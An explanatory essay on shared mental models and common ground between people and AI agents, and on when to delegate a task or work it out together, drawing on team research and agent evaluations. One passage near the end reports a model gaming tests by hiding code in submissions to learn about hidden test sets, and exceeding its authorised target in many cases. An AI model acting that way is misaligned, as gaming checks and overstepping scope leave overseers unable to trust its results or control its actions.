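# Shared mental models between people and AI agents, compared with instruction-following

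## What shared understanding adds to following instructions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions of its own, such as searching files, editing a document or sending a message. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text. A person usually directs an agent by typing a request. In instruction-following, the agent treats that request as the statement of what the person wants and carries it out, filling any gaps by inference. The person and the agent can also build compatible pictures of the task and of each other, which both rely on and correct. Psychologists who study human teams call such pictures a shared mental model.

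The idea of shared mental models grew out of work with military teams around 1990. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) quotes two of the idea's originators, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who observed that expert crews "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate". Cannon-Bowers and Salas attributed this to each member knowing enough about the job and the others to predict what the others would do. An agent that works unattended for an hour faces a similar problem when it reaches choices the request never mentioned, because it must either stop and ask or predict what the person would say.

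### Mental models, and what sharing them means

A mental model is a simplified picture of how something behaves, which its holder uses to explain and predict that behavior. It is often wrong in places. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022), a review of the research, repeats an example from the psychologist Donald Norman, in which people press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than the machine needs. Their model of the calculator is inaccurate but serves them well. The review also distinguishes a model from knowledge of a current state. Knowing that a spreadsheet has 4,000 rows this morning is knowledge of its state, whereas someone who knows how rows get into it and what happens when two departments edit it at once has a model, because they can predict what will happen on other days.

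In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that members of a good team share up to four models, covering the equipment, the task, how the team interacts, and what individual teammates are like. Later researchers mostly group these into two. The taskwork model covers the job itself, which the National Academies chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* describes as including procedures, strategies, equipment limits and likely problems. The teamwork model covers what each member knows, can do and may decide, and how information passes between them. Between a person and an agent, much of the teamwork model consists of mundane details, such as which files the agent can open, whether it may delete anything, and which parts of the result the person will check.

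Some researchers dislike using the word "team" for people working with AI. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman worries that talk of teammates will mislead users, and he prefers terms like "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the person stays in control. The National Academies committee keeps the word. It holds that interdependence makes a team, and it rejects the assumption that calling a person and an AI system a team gives them equal responsibilities or authority. On that view, an agent can have a good teamwork model whose main content is that the person decides.

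Team members need compatible knowledge rather than identical knowledge, so the word "shared" is also slightly misleading. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who knew exactly the same things would be a worse team than the usual pair. Compatible knowledge includes knowing who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, allowing that collaborators may hold different interpretations, or even disagree, provided they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

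Agreement does not make a model right. Two partners can hold the same picture of a task, work together smoothly, and do the wrong thing. Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a shared model should require accuracy. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues, whose 2010 analysis set out to treat people and AI agents interchangeably, count two models as shared to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions, whether or not those answers are accurate. Andrews and colleagues see why agreement can be enough for some matters. If everyone passes on the right in a corridor, there is no further fact about whether the right was correct. But people can agree about how an aircraft flies or what the law requires and still be wrong. Most work that people hand to agents involves plenty of both kinds of question, so a useful shared model has to be compatible on matters of convention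 and accurate on matters of fact.

### Common ground

Each partner has a separate mental model. Common ground is what both partners take to be known and know that they both take to be known. Without the second condition, one partner may have to state what the other already knows. For example, a manager may know that Friday's mailing goes out by post, and an agent may have read this in her calendar, but she still has to tell the agent unless she can count on its knowing.

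Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave the standard account of how people build common ground in 1991, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes it in the context of AI systems. In the process Clark and Brennan call grounding, one party presents something and the other accepts it or signals a problem. People usually want positive evidence that the other has understood, such as a "yes", a relevant next remark or continued attention. They move on once the understanding is sufficient for their present purpose, a threshold called the grounding criterion.

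People set a higher criterion for mutual understanding when more is at stake. In one study that Poelitz and colleagues describe, pairs worked out the layout of a bank and were later tested on what they remembered. A shared workspace improved recall of the arguments but did not significantly affect recall of the solutions. The researchers thought that people without the workspace had made sure they agreed on the solution, their main concern, but had let an argument pass as long as nobody objected to it.

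Clark and Brennan add a principle of least collaborative effort, under which the parties try to minimize the total work of reaching understanding. Offering a rough message, checking whether it was understood and repairing it often takes less work than composing a perfect one. The work also decreases with practice. In experiments from the 1960s, Robert Krauss and his collaborators had people describe unfamiliar figures to each other by telephone. As the conversation went on, the pairs settled on their own references and needed fewer and fewer words. Once a pair has grounded such a reference, they tend to keep using it, even when a more efficient one becomes available.

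On this account, a short request from one colleague to another is usually a rough first attempt, and the person making it expects a question if anything is unclear. An agent that treats the request as a finished specification is making a mistake, because the request is only the start of an exchange.

Language models may not be able to share common ground in the full sense. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can produce what looks like grounding by repeating the other party's words, without any shared plan or goal. They suggest that aiming for mutual knowledge and mutual belief may not make sense for such systems, so their benchmark tests for success in coordinated action. Similarly, Lindley and colleagues use "understands" to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. The word has the same meaning here and does not imply that the agent has experiences.

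### How language models learn to follow instructions

After its first training, a language model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers use two further kinds of training to make it respond to requests. In supervised training, they show the model sample requests with good responses, many written by people, and it learns to imitate them. Then human raters compare responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

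In the usual form, the reward model gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a request $x$, and developers fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring response $A$ to response $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the chance is one half, and it rises towards one as $A$ pulls ahead.

The inputs to $r$ are the request, any conversation before it, and the response. There is no separate term for the person who asked, what she knows, what she thinks the agent can do, or what she would have said if it had asked her. The method assumes that the text determines which response is better, or at least that a rater can tell. But the rater is seldom the person who asked, and when a request leaves something open, he relies on his own interpretation. From many raters, the model learns something like the most common interpretation.

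Raters who compare single replies can undervalue a clarifying question because they never see the better answer it makes possible a turn later. The mathematics doesn't require single-reply comparisons, so developers can rate whole conversations and reward well-chosen questions. Many also train agents on tasks where a program checks the result, such as code that must pass a set of tests. This avoids relying on a rater's guesses, but someone still sets the goal before the agent starts.

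### One request, four ways of handling it

Suppose the marketing manager of a small furniture firm tells an agent, "Clean up the customer list before Friday's mailing." The list is a spreadsheet that has grown for ten years and contains duplicates, dead addresses, and many people who haven't bought anything in a long time.

An agent that follows instructions literally gives "clean up" its ordinary meaning in data work. It deletes exact duplicates, fixes capitalization, and removes rows with missing fields, including several hundred with no email address. It then reports that the list is clean, which is true by its own standard. But the mailing is a printed catalogue, and the people without email addresses are mostly older customers who order by post.

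**Inferred intent.** Here the agent works out what the request is for. It finds the printer's booking in the manager's calendar and concludes that a clean list is one that gets a single catalogue to each household that should receive one. So it keeps the rows without email addresses, checks the postcodes, merges couples at the same address and removes everyone marked in the sheet as having opted out of mailings. It works on a copy in case it has guessed wrong. This is much better, and a capable instruction-following agent can do it. However, the manager reads "opt-outs removed" and stops worrying about them. Customers also opt out by telephone, and the support staff record those requests in a system that she wrongly assumes the agent can open. The agent has a decent model of her goal but no model of what she believes about the agent, so it has no reason to mention the gap.

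**Mutual modelling.** Each side keeps a model of the other, including what the other believes about it, and revises that model as they work. The agent knows that the manager has never had to think about where opt-outs are stored and would take "removed" to mean all of them. So it reports that it removed the opt-outs in the sheet, that the telephone ones are in a system it can't access, and that somebody with access needs to export them by Wednesday. The manager remembers from the spring that the agent merges people too readily when they share a surname and a street, so she looks through the merged households and separates a father from his grown-up son. Neither has to check everything, because each knows roughly where the other is likely to go wrong.

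**A goal worked out together.** In the versions so far, the manager knew what she wanted and the agent had to find out, but often the person does not quite know. Suppose the agent notices that about a third of the households have ordered nothing for three years, and asks whether they should get the catalogue. Dropping them would be normal housekeeping, but the manager had not realised there were so many, and the question makes her think about what the mailing is for. She would like to win some of them back, but the print budget will not cover everyone, so the agent works out what a shorter leaflet for the lapsed customers would cost. She likes the leaflet but changes the agent's suggested cut-off from three years to five, because people do not buy sofas that often. They now take "clean" to mean a list in two parts with nobody deleted, which neither had in mind on Monday. They also agree that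 the agent may merge records by itself, but only the manager may remove a customer permanently.

The cases differ mainly in what the agent treats as fixed. An agent that executes instructions literally treats the wording as fixed. An agent that infers intent is flexible about the wording but treats the goal as fixed, and assumes the manager already has that goal in mind. With mutual modelling, the agent also stops assuming that she will understand its report as intended. When they work out the goal together, the goal is open too, but her authority to settle it remains fixed.

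Poelitz and colleagues similarly arrange uses of AI by how much common ground each one needs. In those that need the least, the input largely determines the output and the person repairs whatever goes wrong. In those that need the most, the person and the AI negotiate goals and scope and revise them as they go. This negotiation takes time, and the manager would be right to find it tiresome for a list of fifty names.

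### What studies of human teams have found

Some evidence supports the claim that shared models help, but it is patchier than summaries tend to suggest, and almost all of it concerns teams of people.

Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues (2000) ran an early test in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related, once for the task and once for the team, and the researchers measured how similar the partners' ratings were. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. Team process, which includes coordination and communication, fully mediated the link to effectiveness, meaning that similarity had no significant direct relation to performance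 once the analysis took process into account. This fits the theory that sharing a mental model helps by making one's partner easier to work with.

Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, studied this question in 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces, each with seven or eight soldiers whom the army had assigned at random. Ten weeks after the teams formed, every soldier rated all 91 pairings of 14 statements about the task, then did the same for 14 statements about the team. Software turned each set of ratings into a network of linked statements. Similarity was the share of links that two soldiers' networks had in common. Accuracy was the similarity between a soldier's network and one averaged from the responses of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six exercises in the jungle.

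Similarity correlated with performance at .29 for taskwork models and .21 for teamwork models, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Accuracy correlated with performance at .42 and .23, respectively. But when Lim and Klein controlled for battalion and entered both taskwork measures together, similarity had the larger weight, .32 against .19. Both measures contributed, though the data do not establish which matters more. Average similarity was about .20, so two soldiers in the same team typically had a fifth of their links in common. Even small differences in this limited overlap were associated with differences in performance.

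Other studies found less evidence that sharing a model helps. *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2005), a later simulator experiment with 70 student teams, found no significant linear relation between sharing a model of the team and doing well, but sharing helped when the model was of high quality. *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models on safety* (Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger, 2005) compared the models of 306 air traffic controllers with the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of shared model it measured predicted either outcome linearly; only their combination did. Lim and Klein tested for an interaction between similarity and accuracy and found none. Samples of this size make it hard to judge how much weight any single pattern deserves.

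DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies, covering 3,738 teams, on team cognition in general, which includes transactive memory as well as shared models. After correction for measurement error, team cognition had a correlation of .38 with performance. The correlation was .44 when someone judged the performance and .31 when researchers measured it objectively. The lower figure is probably safer to rely on, since a judge may give a team credit for appearing to think alike. Laboratory and field studies gave similar results, at .37 and .35. Two better-known factors, how cohesive a team is and how well its members coordinate their actions, together explained 11.6 per cent of the differences in performance. Adding team cognition raised the total to 18.4 per cent, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

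In this meta-analysis, team performance correlated at .32 with similar or accurate mental models and at .44 with complementary knowledge, where members know different things and know who knows what. This is somewhat encouraging for work with agents, because people and agents are very different, and dividing knowledge seems to serve teams at least as well as having it overlap.

The other detail conflicts with the original theory, under which shared models should matter most when there is no time to talk. Among "action teams" such as combat units, the correlation between similar or accurate models and performance was only .25. It was .40 for teams that make decisions and .52 for project teams, whose work looks more like cleaning a customer list than combat does. The .52 rests on just three studies.

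None of this proves that better shared models cause better results, since a team of quick learners would probably have both. The mediation findings make a causal explanation more credible but not certain, because the researchers mostly measured understanding that people had developed in the ordinary way instead of manipulating it.

### What does not carry over to AI

Andrews and colleagues reviewed the research to see how much of it applies when one partner is an AI system. They concluded that no study had yet quantitatively linked any version of the idea to better performance in human-AI teams, and that none had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members.

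The closest attempts did not directly compare the person's model with the agent's. Felix Gervits and colleagues reported in 2020 what they called the first empirical support for shared mental models in human-agent teams, but the robots shared those models with each other, and the researchers did not elicit the person's. Nader Hanna and Deborah Richards found in 2018 that shared models were associated with trust and team performance when people worked with virtual characters. They measured sharing by asking the people how well they thought they and the characters understood each other. A manager who wrongly believes that her agent can see the telephone opt-outs would score well on that measure, because it records her belief without checking it.

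Part of the trouble is that the standard instruments, such as attitude scales and interviews, suit only the human partner. The review says an AI system cannot easily complete either, but it appeared in spring 2022, before chat-based language models came into wide use. An agent will now answer any interview question, though its answer may not match whatever drives its actions. The review suggests asking both partners concrete questions about the state of the task and the team and comparing their answers, which still looks sensible.

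Their observation that a system built for a task normally has no model of its users needs a similar update. A language model can infer a good deal about what a person probably wants, but that does not mean it tracks what this manager believes and corrects that picture as the week goes on.

The difference between human teams and human-agent teams that has held up best is in who adapts. Two people who form a team change towards each other, often by arguing. In one study that the reviewers cite, the growth of shared models was associated with openly airing and resolving disagreements. An agent may adjust a good deal within a conversation, but its developers have fixed much of how it behaves, including what it can reach, what it retains and when it hands control back. Andrews and colleagues argue that for these fixed behaviours, similarity between the person's model and the agent's is no longer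 a sufficient measure. The person has to learn the correct expectations. If the manager and the agent agree on Friday that it will treat next month's list the same way, but the agent keeps no memory between sessions, their shared model is false.

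## Choosing between delegating a task and working it out together

Anyone starting a job with an agent has to decide how much to talk through and how much to hand over. Delegating means handing over a task with a stated aim, limits and a check on the result. This takes more preparation than a one-line request, but the person can then leave the agent to work alone. When they work the task out together, the person stays involved while they settle the goal and the plan. Many jobs need some of each. The furniture firm's manager had to discuss who should get the catalogue, but she would have gained nothing from discussing how to recognise a duplicate row.

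### Five questions to ask before starting

Whether to delegate a task depends partly on whether the goal is settled, because a brief can only contain what its writer already knows. To check, the person can imagine two finished results that differ in some important way. If she can say which she would prefer and why, she can put that in the brief, but careful wording won't supply an answer she doesn't have.

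Whether to delegate also depends on who holds the knowledge. An agent can work alone when everything it needs is in files it can open. If some of it is only in the person's head, she must write it down or stay available, and she often can't tell which parts matter until the agent needs them.

How much harm a wrong guess does depends on whether she can check the result and whether she can undo a mistake. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list both among eleven task characteristics relevant to delegation. They point out that people can use an agent they have no reason to trust if the result can be checked conclusively, as with a formal proof, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or laborious supervision. They illustrate reversibility by contrasting drafting an email with sending one. When a single step is irreversible, requiring approval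 for that step is usually enough, without discussing the whole job.

The main drawback of talking a task through is the time and attention it takes. Privacy is another concern, because a task that needs a lot of background requires the person to reveal a lot of it.

| | Convert 300 invoices to another file format | Fix a bug that has tests | Plan a year of research | Get career advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
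| **Goal settled?** | Yes | Mostly: a failing test should pass | Only roughly | Often not |
| **Knowledge split?** | No, it is all in the files | A little: the person may know why odd-looking code is there | Yes: the agent has the literature, the person her budget and interests | Heavily: only the person knows her own life |
| **Result checkable?** | Yes, by comparing counts and totals | Largely, though tests cover only the cases someone thought of | Hardly, until months later | Perhaps not for years |
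| **Mistake undoable?** | Yes, if the originals remain | Yes, until release | The plan, yes; the year, no | The advice, yes; a resignation, often not |
| **Cost of talking** | More than the job is worth | Moderate | Small beside the project | Time is cheap, privacy may not be |
| **Sensible choice** | Delegate | Delegate, and review before release | Settle the question together, delegate the literature search | Work it out together; the person decides |

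The topic of a request does not show whether the person wants to delegate the task or work it out together. Someone who asks what physiotherapists earn is asking about careers, but she wants a figure, and a conversation about her values would only annoy her.

### The choice in minutes

Suppose a person wants a two-page summary of customer complaints for her board. She can delegate it with a 10-minute brief and a 15-minute check, and if the result is wrong, which happens with probability $p$, putting it right takes her another 60 minutes. Or she can spend 25 minutes talking it through with the agent. The check then takes only 10 minutes, because she already knows how the summary works, and the chance of a redo falls to 0.05. The numbers are invented, and they count only her time. On average, the two options cost

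$$\text{delegating} = 10 + 15 + 60p, \qquad \text{together} = 25 + 10 + 60 \times 0.05 = 38.$$

If three delegated summaries in ten go wrong, delegating costs 43 minutes and talking is the better choice. At one in ten it costs 31, and the conversation wastes seven minutes. The two break even at

$$p^* = 0.05 + \frac{35 - 25}{60} \approx 0.22.$$

Here 0.05 is the failure rate that remains after talking, and the fraction is the extra time joint work takes divided by the time a redo takes. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how long a redo takes. If it took four hours, delegation would save time only if its failure rate were below about 0.09. With a 15-minute redo, delegation would save time up to a failure rate of about 0.72, so it would be sensible to let the agent try and throw away the failures.

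Checks also miss some bad summaries. If either check misses one in five, and each one that reaches the board takes five hours to fix, the average failure takes 108 minutes to fix instead of 60, and the break-even point drops to about 0.14.

In practice the person rarely knows $p$. If two of her last ten delegated summaries went wrong, a 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent, so either delegating or working together could be the better choice. A quicker option is to delegate but ask for a short plan first. If reading the plan takes five minutes, it saves time on average whenever it lowers the chance of a redo by more than about 8 percentage points.

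### When the person does not yet know what she wants

This arithmetic assumes that she will recognise a bad result when she sees one. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. They argue that people often turn to an AI system while their goal is still abstract, but phrase the request as an instruction. The system fills in the missing decisions and returns something that looks finished, so the person never does the thinking that would have clarified her goal.

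They describe three ways this can go wrong. In premature execution, the system carries out a request before the person has formed the preferences it depends on, as when someone asks for an essay and gets a structure, tone and argument she never chose. In false satisfaction, the exchange feels successful at the time but works against the person's longer-term interests, as when a student who needed to learn the method receives a solved problem set. In anchoring, an early output becomes the reference point for everything after it, so the person edits the first draft instead of considering a different one.

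The argument distinguishes intent that is hidden from intent that is still being formed. It holds that machine-learning research mostly treats the user's intent as hidden but stable, as in methods that train models to ask clarifying questions and in assistance games, where the person knows the true reward and the agent has to learn it. Research on human-computer interaction more often treats intent as something people construct by reflecting and comparing. The difference affects what an agent should do. Asking the manager which address format the printer needs can work, because she already knows the answer. Asking her in the abstract how long a customer must be inactive to count as lapsed would not have produced the five-year cut-off, because she had no cut-off in mind until she saw a three-year one and thought about sofas.

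Jo and colleagues want assistants to infer what kind of task a person is doing and how far she has got, then match the help to that stage. A writer with a vague idea would get questions or contrasting angles, while one with a full outline would get a draft. For deciding when to gather more context, they propose minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,M(\hat{y}) + \lambda C,$$

where $M(\hat{y})$ is the cost of a wrong response $\hat{y}$, $C$ is the cost of asking, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the designer weighs the asking. It is the same trade-off as in the complaints summary, except that $M$ includes harm the person may not notice, which nobody yet knows how to measure well.

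The claims about behavior come from earlier cited studies, which found that people often write vague prompts, explore by trial and error instead of planning, and struggle to state requirements up front when a task has many interdependent parts. Other cited work finds that models tend to agree with users and to sound too confident. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how often it leaves people worse off.

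The researchers' own test was small. They wrote prompts about writing, studying and mathematics, some with background about an imagined user, and ran them on two systems from earlier research on asking and collaborating. They judged the answers themselves, and no users took part. One system, CollabLLM, often produced complete answers too early. The other, Star-Gate, asked too many questions. When asked to improve a paragraph about a girl playing football, it asked about the user's social life. More context did not reliably help. CollabLLM asked about the cause when told only that someone kept procrastinating on maths homework, but moved quickly to productivity tips when also told that she was depressed and overloaded. These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often, and they are weak evidence about current commercial assistants.

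The rest is a position about what alignment research should optimise. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that it risks paternalism. The same maths problem might come from a student who needs to learn or an engineer who needs the answer, and the engineer would reasonably resent a tutorial. They also propose measures that would make the position testable. They would measure false satisfaction as any drop in a person's satisfaction between the end of the session and a later date, which requires going back to people. Their anchoring measure, the similarity between early outputs and the final product, seems weaker because it would also be high when a person had sound reasons to keep a good first suggestion.

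An early draft isn't always harmful, since the manager found her cut-off by reacting to a draft that had it wrong. Whether the agent presents the draft as one option or as the finished job probably matters more than how early it appears. Conversation doesn't guarantee that the partners will consider enough alternatives either. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, argue that partners who agree closely can move quickly to a mediocre solution, while moderate disagreement takes more coordination but covers more alternatives. They derive this from a conceptual model and have not tested it, but it is consistent with the point that two partners can share an understanding of a task and both be wrong.

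### What happens when people and AI work on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that reported how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation of systems.

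A person and an AI working together usually did better than the person alone, with an average effect of 0.64 in Hedges' g, which measures the difference between averages in units of the typical spread of scores. But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an average effect of −0.23 (95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with that better partner, the combination lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something. The gain was not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creation tasks.

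Which partner was stronger mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

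Few of these experiments tested either delegation or joint work in the sense used here. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so nobody had to work out a goal. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, and their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against discussing an unsettled goal, but better evidence against having a person second-guess an agent on a settled task that the agent does better.

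*AI-teaming*, a review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), found that closely intertwined human-AI teams usually did worse than teams made up only of people or only of AI systems. The reasons it gives include coordination failures and people's poor mental models of the AI. In one study it covers, participants said that an AI teammate had made it harder to build a shared model. The teammate was actually a person, so some of the difficulty evidently comes from what people expect of a machine.

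*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still described such collaboration as ad hoc and often disappointing, and noted that agents are hard to align with people's goals because people have trouble stating them. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported more favourable results from a different kind of study, an 11-week investigation of research at the AI developer Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely through researchers who used it as an assistant and stayed in control.

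In that case, people and AI apparently worked well together on a hard, open-ended job. But there was no comparison group, and staff estimates of being about 12 times as productive came from informal polls and interviews. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain.

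METR has also estimated a break-even point for agents working alone, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, and the break-even point was the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve equal improvement. For six models, it lay between $0 and $3,300. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget, but less on a larger one. The human costs were rough estimates, and METR did not test agents and humans working together.

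### What good delegation requires

Delegation here means a way of getting a job done, though it can also serve as a general aim for AI alignment. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which also transfer authority and responsibility, specify roles and boundaries, make the intent clear and establish grounds for trust. Under this definition, delegating intelligently takes more than splitting a job into pieces and sending them out.

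Under "contract-first decomposition", a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until each piece can be verified with available methods. Before work starts, the delegator and agent also agree on resources, how often the agent will report, who may inspect the work, what private data the agent may see, and whether it should follow a narrow specification or may set its own sub-goals.

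For the customer list, the brief would be perhaps half a page long. The aim is to send one catalogue to each household that should get one. The agent may merge records on a copy but may not remove anyone permanently. It reports any source of opt-outs it can't open. The manager checks 30 merged households and compares the totals before the file goes to the printer.

A brief like this still leaves gaps, and an agent may fill them too readily. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of orders people carry out without thinking. They want agents to leave that zone when a request is permissible but ambiguous in context, and question it or ask a person to confirm it. They also recognise that when a task is short, predictable and unimportant, it falls below a "complexity floor", where setting up the delegation takes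 more effort than the task is worth.

The framework is a proposal written largely with markets of AI agents in mind, and the paper does not test it. Its rule about verification is also limited, because someone can divide a research plan into a literature list, a budget and a timetable and check each one without learning whether the research is worth doing. The framework partly allows for this. Under it, highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what is valuable and give repeated feedback, which is close to working the task out together.

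An agent may also aim at the agreed check itself, which makes passing it weaker evidence that the task was done well. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR cautions that the wording of the prompts can affect how often cheating occurs.

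OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports progress on keeping agents within their limits. In OpenAI's own evaluation of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and its successor did so in none. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and it covers only the scope of authority. An agent can stay within its authority and still pursue the wrong version of the goal.

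### Longer tasks put more decisions under one instruction

METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6's predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours. At an 80 per cent success rate, the newer Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of four hours.

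The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours because few of its tasks are too hard for the model. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, warns that measurement is also becoming harder.

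Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring makes its tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. So a 12-hour horizon describes 12 hours of work on a goal that someone else has already settled. The essay on Naam's site puts the 80 per cent horizon for real requests inside AI companies at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be several times faster. But the need for an adjustment suggests that unclear requests are common even among AI researchers.

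Longer jobs involve more choices. Suppose every 20 minutes of human work contains one choice the person would care about, and the agent makes each one as she would have 98 per cent of the time. A 20-minute job then has a 98 per cent chance of matching what she wanted. A 12-hour job contains 36 such choices, and the chance that all of them match is only about 48 per cent ($0.98^{36} \approx 0.48$). Real choices aren't independent, since one misunderstanding of the goal can spoil many of them, and not every mismatch requires a redo. Even so, an agent reliable enough for short requests may not be reliable enough for a long one under the same brief, and redoing the long job will take more time.

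It therefore makes sense to ask the five questions about each part of a long job separately. A twelve-hour job, for example, may consist of ten hours of work like file conversion, which the agent can do alone, and two hours of work like research planning, which the person should be there for.

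## What each side must know about the other

When a person and an agent spend two hours planning a job together, each relies on a mental model of the other. They also do so, to a lesser extent, during the ten hours the agent then works alone. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to specify what two parties must believe and intend in order to act together. Their theories provide a list of requirements that a person can use to test both an agent and herself.

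For example, on Wednesday morning the furniture firm's manager tells her agent, "Send the catalogue cover to the photographer for approval. The printer needs it by five." The agent sends the file at ten o'clock. A minute later it receives an automatic reply saying that the photographer is away until Thursday.

### What makes an activity joint

People can coordinate without acting together. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) uses traffic as an example. Drivers on an ordinary road adjust to one another through signs and rules, but this isn't teamwork. Drivers who decide to travel as a convoy are acting together, so if one of them breaks down, the others have a reason to stop.

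In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what he called "shared cooperative activity". Each partner intends that they act together through subplans that mesh, and all this is common knowledge between them. Subplans mesh when the partners can carry out all of them. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it red and the other blue, their subplans clash. If one cares only about the color and the other only about the price of the paint, their subplans can probably mesh. Bratman also expected partners to respond to each other as they go, stay committed to the activity, and help when the other gets stuck. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out a later version, in which each partner's intention also depends on the other's intention continuing. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, uses Bratman's framework to identify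 practical design questions, including how agents should offer and ask for help.

By 10:01, the manager and the agent no longer meet Bratman's conditions. She has filled her afternoon with meetings because she expects the approval to arrive, but the agent's plan ended when it sent the file, so her subplan depends on something that neither of them is doing.

Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intention deals directly with this moment. Someone working alone who finds that her goal is impossible can simply drop it, but a team member who does that silently leaves a partner working towards a dead goal. Cohen and Levesque therefore give team members a "weak goal", which survives the discovery that the original one is finished. Slightly simplified, partner $x$ has a weak goal $p$ when

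$$(B_x \neg p \wedge G_x\, p) \;\vee\; (B_x\, e \wedge G_x\, MB\, e).$$

$B_x$ means that $x$ believes something, $G_x$ that $x$ has it as a goal, and $MB$ that the partners mutually believe it. The statement $e$ is that $p$ is over, because the team has achieved it, cannot achieve it or no longer has a reason to. A partner with this weak goal is either still pursuing $p$ or trying to make sure that everyone knows it is over. In a joint commitment, both partners want $p$, and both keep the weak goal until they mutually believe that $p$ is over, even if one of them already knows it is. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarize the rule in the same way. When a partner concludes that the goal has been met or never will be, that partner gains a new goal of making this mutually believed. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, had already made the general point that a team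 must be aware of, and care about, the status of the whole effort.

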